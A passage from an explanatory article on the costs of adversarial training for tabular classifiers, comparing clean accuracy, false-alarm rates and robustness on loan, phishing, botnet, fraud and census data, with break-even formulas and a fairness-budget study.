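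STG's recall on the loans fell from 66.4% to 15.6% for a similar reason. The network flagged far fewer loans as likely defaults, and its precision rose from 31.7% to 43.2%. Its AUC fell from 0.709 to 0.679, which is a real loss but much smaller than you would expect from the fall in recall.

The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision and recall. Each cell again compares standard with adversarial training:

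| Data and network | Accuracy, all rows | False-alarm rate | MCC | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 63.3% → 59.0% | 38.4% → 44.8% | 0.254 → 0.233 | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| Loans, RLN | 64.1% → 62.8% | 37.0% → 39.0% | 0.255 → 0.245 | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| Phishing, RLN | 94.5% → 93.3% | 5.5% → 8.6% | 0.891 → 0.867 | 10.8% → 56.2% |
| Phishing, STG | 92.0% → 86.2% | 9.5% → 21.8% | 0.839 → 0.734 | 58.0% → 90.0% |
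| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 81.0% → 79.4% | 18.6% → 20.4% | 0.383 → 0.373 | 45.9% → 65.1% |

Robustness had a drawback in all of these cases. Per 1,000 ordinary loans, the adversarially trained TabTransformer caught about 8 more defaults but wrongly flagged about 51 more borrowers who repaid. STG scored 90.0% on attacked phishing links but wrongly flagged more than a fifth of legitimate links.

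High false-alarm rates also make the scores under attack less impressive. The adversarially trained TabTransformer flagged about 51% of all loans. A lender who refused 51% of applicants at random would catch about 51% of defaulters, whether or not they misreported anything, so the network's 70.3% under attack is better than chance, but not dramatically so.

Adversarial training raised or preserved recall on clean rows in 12 of the 20 combinations of data and network, but it lowered AUC in 19 of the 20. AUC fell by less than one point in 13 cases, and the six larger falls were all in TabNet and STG. Adversarial training therefore did little to worsen how the other three networks ranked cases, and much of the change in their errors probably came from shifted scores. The Lending Club transformer tested by Niewzwaag and colleagues showed the opposite shift, with higher accuracy but lower recall.

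VIME on the botnet data comes closest to gaining robustness without losing clean performance. Its recall under attack rose from 40.8% to 94.0% while its MCC stayed at 0.974.

Choosing a neural network can itself reduce accuracy. Undefended boosted trees had the highest AUC on four of the five datasets, including 0.887 on the intensive-care data, where the best network reached 0.874. That gap is larger than the typical loss from adversarial training, so a developer should compare the adversarially trained network with the best model available, not just with the same network without a defence.

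### Synthetic rows and larger budgets

The table compares some adversarially trained networks that had different rows added to their training data. Except for those made by CutMix, the added rows came from five neural networks that generate rows similar to the training data. TVAE is an autoencoder for tables, CTGAN trains two competing networks, and GOGGLE learns how the features depend on one another.

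| Data and network | Added rows | Recall under attack | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, VIME | None | 10.4% | 35.0% | 0.250 |
| Loans, VIME | TVAE | 66.1% | 38.7% | 0.240 |
| Loans, VIME | CTGAN | 76.8% | 53.3% | 0.220 |
| Phishing, RLN | None | 56.2% | 8.6% | 0.867 |
| Phishing, RLN | GOGGLE | 66.1% | 8.6% | 0.853 |
| Intensive care, VIME | None | 52.1% | 17.3% | 0.376 |
| Intensive care, VIME | CTGAN | 100% | 100% | 0 |

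Synthetic rows from TVAE made adversarial training work for VIME on the loan data, where it had barely helped before, and the false-alarm rate rose by less than four percentage points. Synthetic rows from GOGGLE helped the RLN phishing detector without adding false alarms, although the detector caught slightly fewer unaltered phishing links.

Simonetto and colleagues measured clean performance by recall on the critical class, and they conclude that CTGAN is the best source of added rows by that measure. However, several networks trained with CTGAN rows scored well because they flagged more cases, and on the intensive-care data VIME predicted death for every patient.

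The same problem affects another of their findings. On the loan data, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy rose from 0.15 with standard training to 0.76 with adversarial training. Both measures are recall on the same class, so a network that flags more loans tends to score higher on both. This may explain some of the correlation, rather than any link between accuracy and robustness.

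Adding rows could also make a network collapse under standard training. On the loan data, TabNet had an MCC of 0.262 with standard training on the original rows and at most 0.031 in the other 13 configurations, six of which used standard training. Simonetto and colleagues compared rows from generators that caused collapse with rows from those that did not, but found no property that explained the difference.

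They also tested the most robust networks against attacks with larger perturbation budgets and longer searches. On the phishing data, VIME, RLN and TabTransformer withstood longer searches better after adversarial training with added rows than after adversarial training alone. When the L2 budget rose from 0.5 to 5, TabNet's recall stayed above 40% with added rows but fell to 0% without them. They did not design attacks around particular defences. This omission matters less here than for defences that add a separate detector, because CAA already attacks the finished network.

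The public leaderboard shows why developers should not choose a model by robust accuracy alone. A screenshot dated 12 June 2024 ranks the STG networks for botnet detection by recall under attack. The top network, trained adversarially with rows generated by TVAE, scored 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms were correct, or about 78 false alarms for every botnet connection it caught. Other STG networks had 95.3% recall under attack and 98.2% precision, and a security team would almost certainly prefer one of those.

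### The undefended model and the masked model

Kireev and colleagues compare each defence with two reference models, one undefended and one masked. A defence that is no more robust than the undefended model has no benefit. In the masked model, every mutable feature is replaced with zero in both training and testing, so nothing the attacker changes can affect its predictions. A defence that is less accurate than the masked model is not worth using, because the masked model is already immune to the attack.

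They measured both models on three datasets:

| Data | Undefended | Masked | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Payment fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On the bot data, masking lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so Kireev and colleagues did not test any other defence there. On the fraud data, masking removed three features, and the resulting model kept about 73% of the undefended model's advantage over guessing. On the home loan data, an attacker could change 28 of the 33 features, and the model kept only about 31% of that advantage when they were masked. Adversarial training can therefore help most when the features an attacker can change carry much of the information.

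Adversarial training for a $30 budget failed the accuracy test on the fraud data. On the home loan data, training with a single budget for all rows always passed, but the resulting models were hardly more robust to profit-seeking attackers than undefended ones.

Undefended models can also be too inaccurate. On the fraud data, the attack success rate was at least 50 percentage points lower against logistic regression than against the TabNet network, but logistic regression was only 62% accurate. The masked model was more accurate than logistic regression and immune to the attack.

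The result also depends on the type of model. In another of their experiments, undefended boosted trees reached 83% on the fraud data and TabNet reached 77%. A masked boosted tree might therefore be more accurate than a masked network, and a developer should use the better of the two as the reference. The masked model's immunity depends on a correct list of mutable features.

### How common attacks have to be

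Suppose a developer has three models. Model A is undefended, with 90% accuracy on ordinary rows and 30% on manipulated ones. Model B has adversarial training and scores 86% and 70%. Model C uses no mutable features and scores 80% on both. If a share q of all rows is manipulated,

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack.

This gives 90 − 60q for A, 86 − 16q for B and 80 for C:

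| Share of rows manipulated | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| 5% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 80.0% |
| 9.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| 20% | 78.0% | 82.8% | 80.0% |
| 37.5% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

A is best when fewer than 9.1% of rows are manipulated, B is best from there up to 37.5%, and C is best beyond that. For any two models, the break-even share is

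clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + accuracy under attack gained).

Moving from A to B loses 4 points and gains 40, so the break-even share is 4/44, or 9.1%. Moving from B to C loses 6 and gains 10, which gives 6/16, or 37.5%.

A defence must be more accurate than the masked model on clean rows to be worth choosing, but that alone is not enough. If B had scored 82% on clean rows and 50% on manipulated ones, it would never have been the best choice, because A would be better when up to 16.7% of rows were manipulated and C would be better above that share.

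The developer also has to estimate q. Expected accuracy is a linear function of q, so the average estimate is enough to choose the most accurate model, even if the true share is quite uncertain. However, q may depend on which model is chosen. If applicants learn that a small misstatement usually gets past model A, more of them will try it, so a low rate of manipulation today is weak evidence that A will remain the best choice. On the other hand, the score under attack can overstate the harm from manipulation, because it assumes that every manipulator finds a change as damaging as the test attack did, and many won't.

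### When one error costs more than the other

Expected accuracy counts a missed default and a wrongly refused loan equally. A lender can instead add up the cost of each kind of error. On the TabularBench loans, suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's false-alarm rate by 6.4 points, which means 51 more wrong refusals among the 800 who would repay. It also raised recall by 4.4 points for honest defaulters and by 62.4 points for those who manipulate their applications. If m is the share of defaulters who do so, the extra defaults caught are

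200 × (0.044 × (1 − m) + 0.624 × m).

The break-even value of m depends on how much a missed default costs compared with a wrong refusal:

| Cost of a missed default, in wrong refusals | Share of defaulters who must manipulate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 1% |

If a missed default costs more than about 5.8 times as much as a wrong refusal, the adversarially trained network would be cheaper even if no applicant manipulated their data. This saving comes from refusing more applicants, not from robustness, and the lender could also get it by lowering the undefended network's cut-off. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, refusal is worthwhile whenever the probability of default times the cost of a missed default exceeds the probability of repayment times the cost of a wrong refusal. At a cost ratio of 5, the cut-off should therefore be 1/6 instead of 0.5. Each model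 should have its best cut-off before the lender compares their costs.

False alarms matter more when the class being detected is rare. In TabularBench, half of the links are phishing. Suppose that in practice only 100 links in 10,000 are. Adversarial training would then make the RLN detector raise roughly 300 more false alarms and catch at most about 45 more phishing links, even if the attacker altered all 100. A missed phishing link would have to do nearly seven times as much harm as a false alarm to justify adversarial training.

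Errors of the same kind can also differ in cost. A missed $2,000 fraud costs as much as ten missed $200 frauds, but it counts as only one miss in recall. Kireev and colleagues found that, at the same accuracy, their row-specific budgets consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than a single budget did. Melo and colleagues measured partial AUC at low false-alarm rates, and their fraud detector lost less than 7% of it on ordinary transactions.

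### Verifying inputs instead

If a lender verifies an applicant's income, income becomes an immutable feature. This gives the same protection as masking the feature, without losing the information it carries.

Suppose verification exposes every false entry, so that model A is 90% accurate on all applications. If 20% of applications would otherwise be manipulated, the best alternative is model B, which is 82.8% accurate. Verification with model A therefore avoids 7.2 more errors per 100 applications than model B does. If an average error costs $1,000, verification is worth up to $72 per application.

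The lender doesn't have to check everyone. In the loan model with three features, the lender refuses anyone with a score above zero, and misreporting can lower the score by up to 0.81. Only approved applicants with scores between −0.81 and 0 could have avoided refusal by misreporting. If 30% of applicants fall in that range, the lender could pay up to $240 per check for the same benefit. If the lender verified only the debt ratio, misreporting the other two features could still shift the score by 0.33, so applicants with scores between −0.33 and 0 might need a further check.

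Automatic checks cost less but catch fewer false entries. A system can quarantine rows that break a known rule, such as one where the loan instalment doesn't match the amount, rate and term. This stops careless manipulation, but attacks such as CAA search for rows that obey the rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues also describe detectors that combine several models to filter out suspicious network traffic before it reaches the main classifier, and a defence that adds engineered constraints that the attacker must satisfy. No study appears to compare input verification directly with adversarial training on the same table, so a lender would need a trial to find out how many false entries its checks catch.

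### Robustness and differences between groups

Adversarial training may reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested this on 45,222 census records, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models did not receive sex as an input, but Rivas and Frank used it to compare predictions for men and women.

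Their main measure of fairness is the parity gap, the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the share of women. They limited it during adversarial training with a budget τ:

(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ.

Both average probabilities come from attacked rows. If the model exceeds the budget, training adds a penalty to the loss that grows over later epochs if the violation continues. A budget of 0.015 allows the averages to differ by up to √0.015, or about 12 percentage points. The budget does not directly limit the parity gap, which depends on how many people fall on each side of the cut-off.

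Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, each three times. The test attack could change six numerical features by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, and the parity gap, before and under attack:

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, standard | 76.5% → 64.1% | 19.0 → 23.9 |
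| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0% → 71.9% | 18.5 → 19.2 |
| Logistic, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 69.1% → 67.3% | 9.1 → 9.2 |
| Network, standard | 78.3% → 62.8% | 18.6 → 24.2 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5% → 74.2% | 18.3 → 18.9 |
| Network, adversarial with τ = 0.015 | 74.3% → 71.1% | 10.0 → 9.6 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the increase in the parity gap under attack but hardly changed the gap on ordinary rows. The fairness budget roughly halved the gap in both conditions and lowered balanced accuracy by another 3 to 5 points.

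According to the break-even formula, the adversarially trained network has a higher expected balanced accuracy than the standard one once about 6% of rows are manipulated. With the fairness budget, this threshold rises to 32%. For logistic regression, the thresholds are 24% and 70%. A lender may have legal or ethical reasons to accept the lower accuracy, but robustness alone would rarely justify it for the logistic model.

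Stricter budgets lowered accuracy much more. Reducing τ from 0.025 to 0.005 cut the logistic model's parity gap under attack from 15.4 points to 0.3, but also lowered its balanced accuracy from 70.7% to 59.0%. The network's gap fell from 14.8 to 2.9 points and its balanced accuracy from 73.1% to 67.0%.

A smaller parity gap can also create a different inequality. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a dataset have high incomes. A perfect model would identify every high earner of either sex and have a parity gap of 20 points. Closing the gap would require it to miss some high-earning men or wrongly label some women as high earners.

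Rivas and Frank found a shift of this kind. The adversarially trained network's recognition rate for high earners was 8.7 percentage points higher for men without the fairness budget, but 8.7 points higher for women with τ = 0.015. In the logistic model, the gap went from 17.3 points in men's favour to 3.0 points in women's, although the final figure varied by more than 4 points between runs and may not differ from zero. Most of the reduction in the parity gap came from predicting high incomes for fewer men rather than for more women.

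The experiment covers one dataset and two simple models. Its training attack took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by only 0.1, a third of the distance allowed in the strongest test. Rivas and Frank did not combine the fairness budget with standard training, so it is unclear whether adversarial training increases or reduces the accuracy lost in achieving parity.
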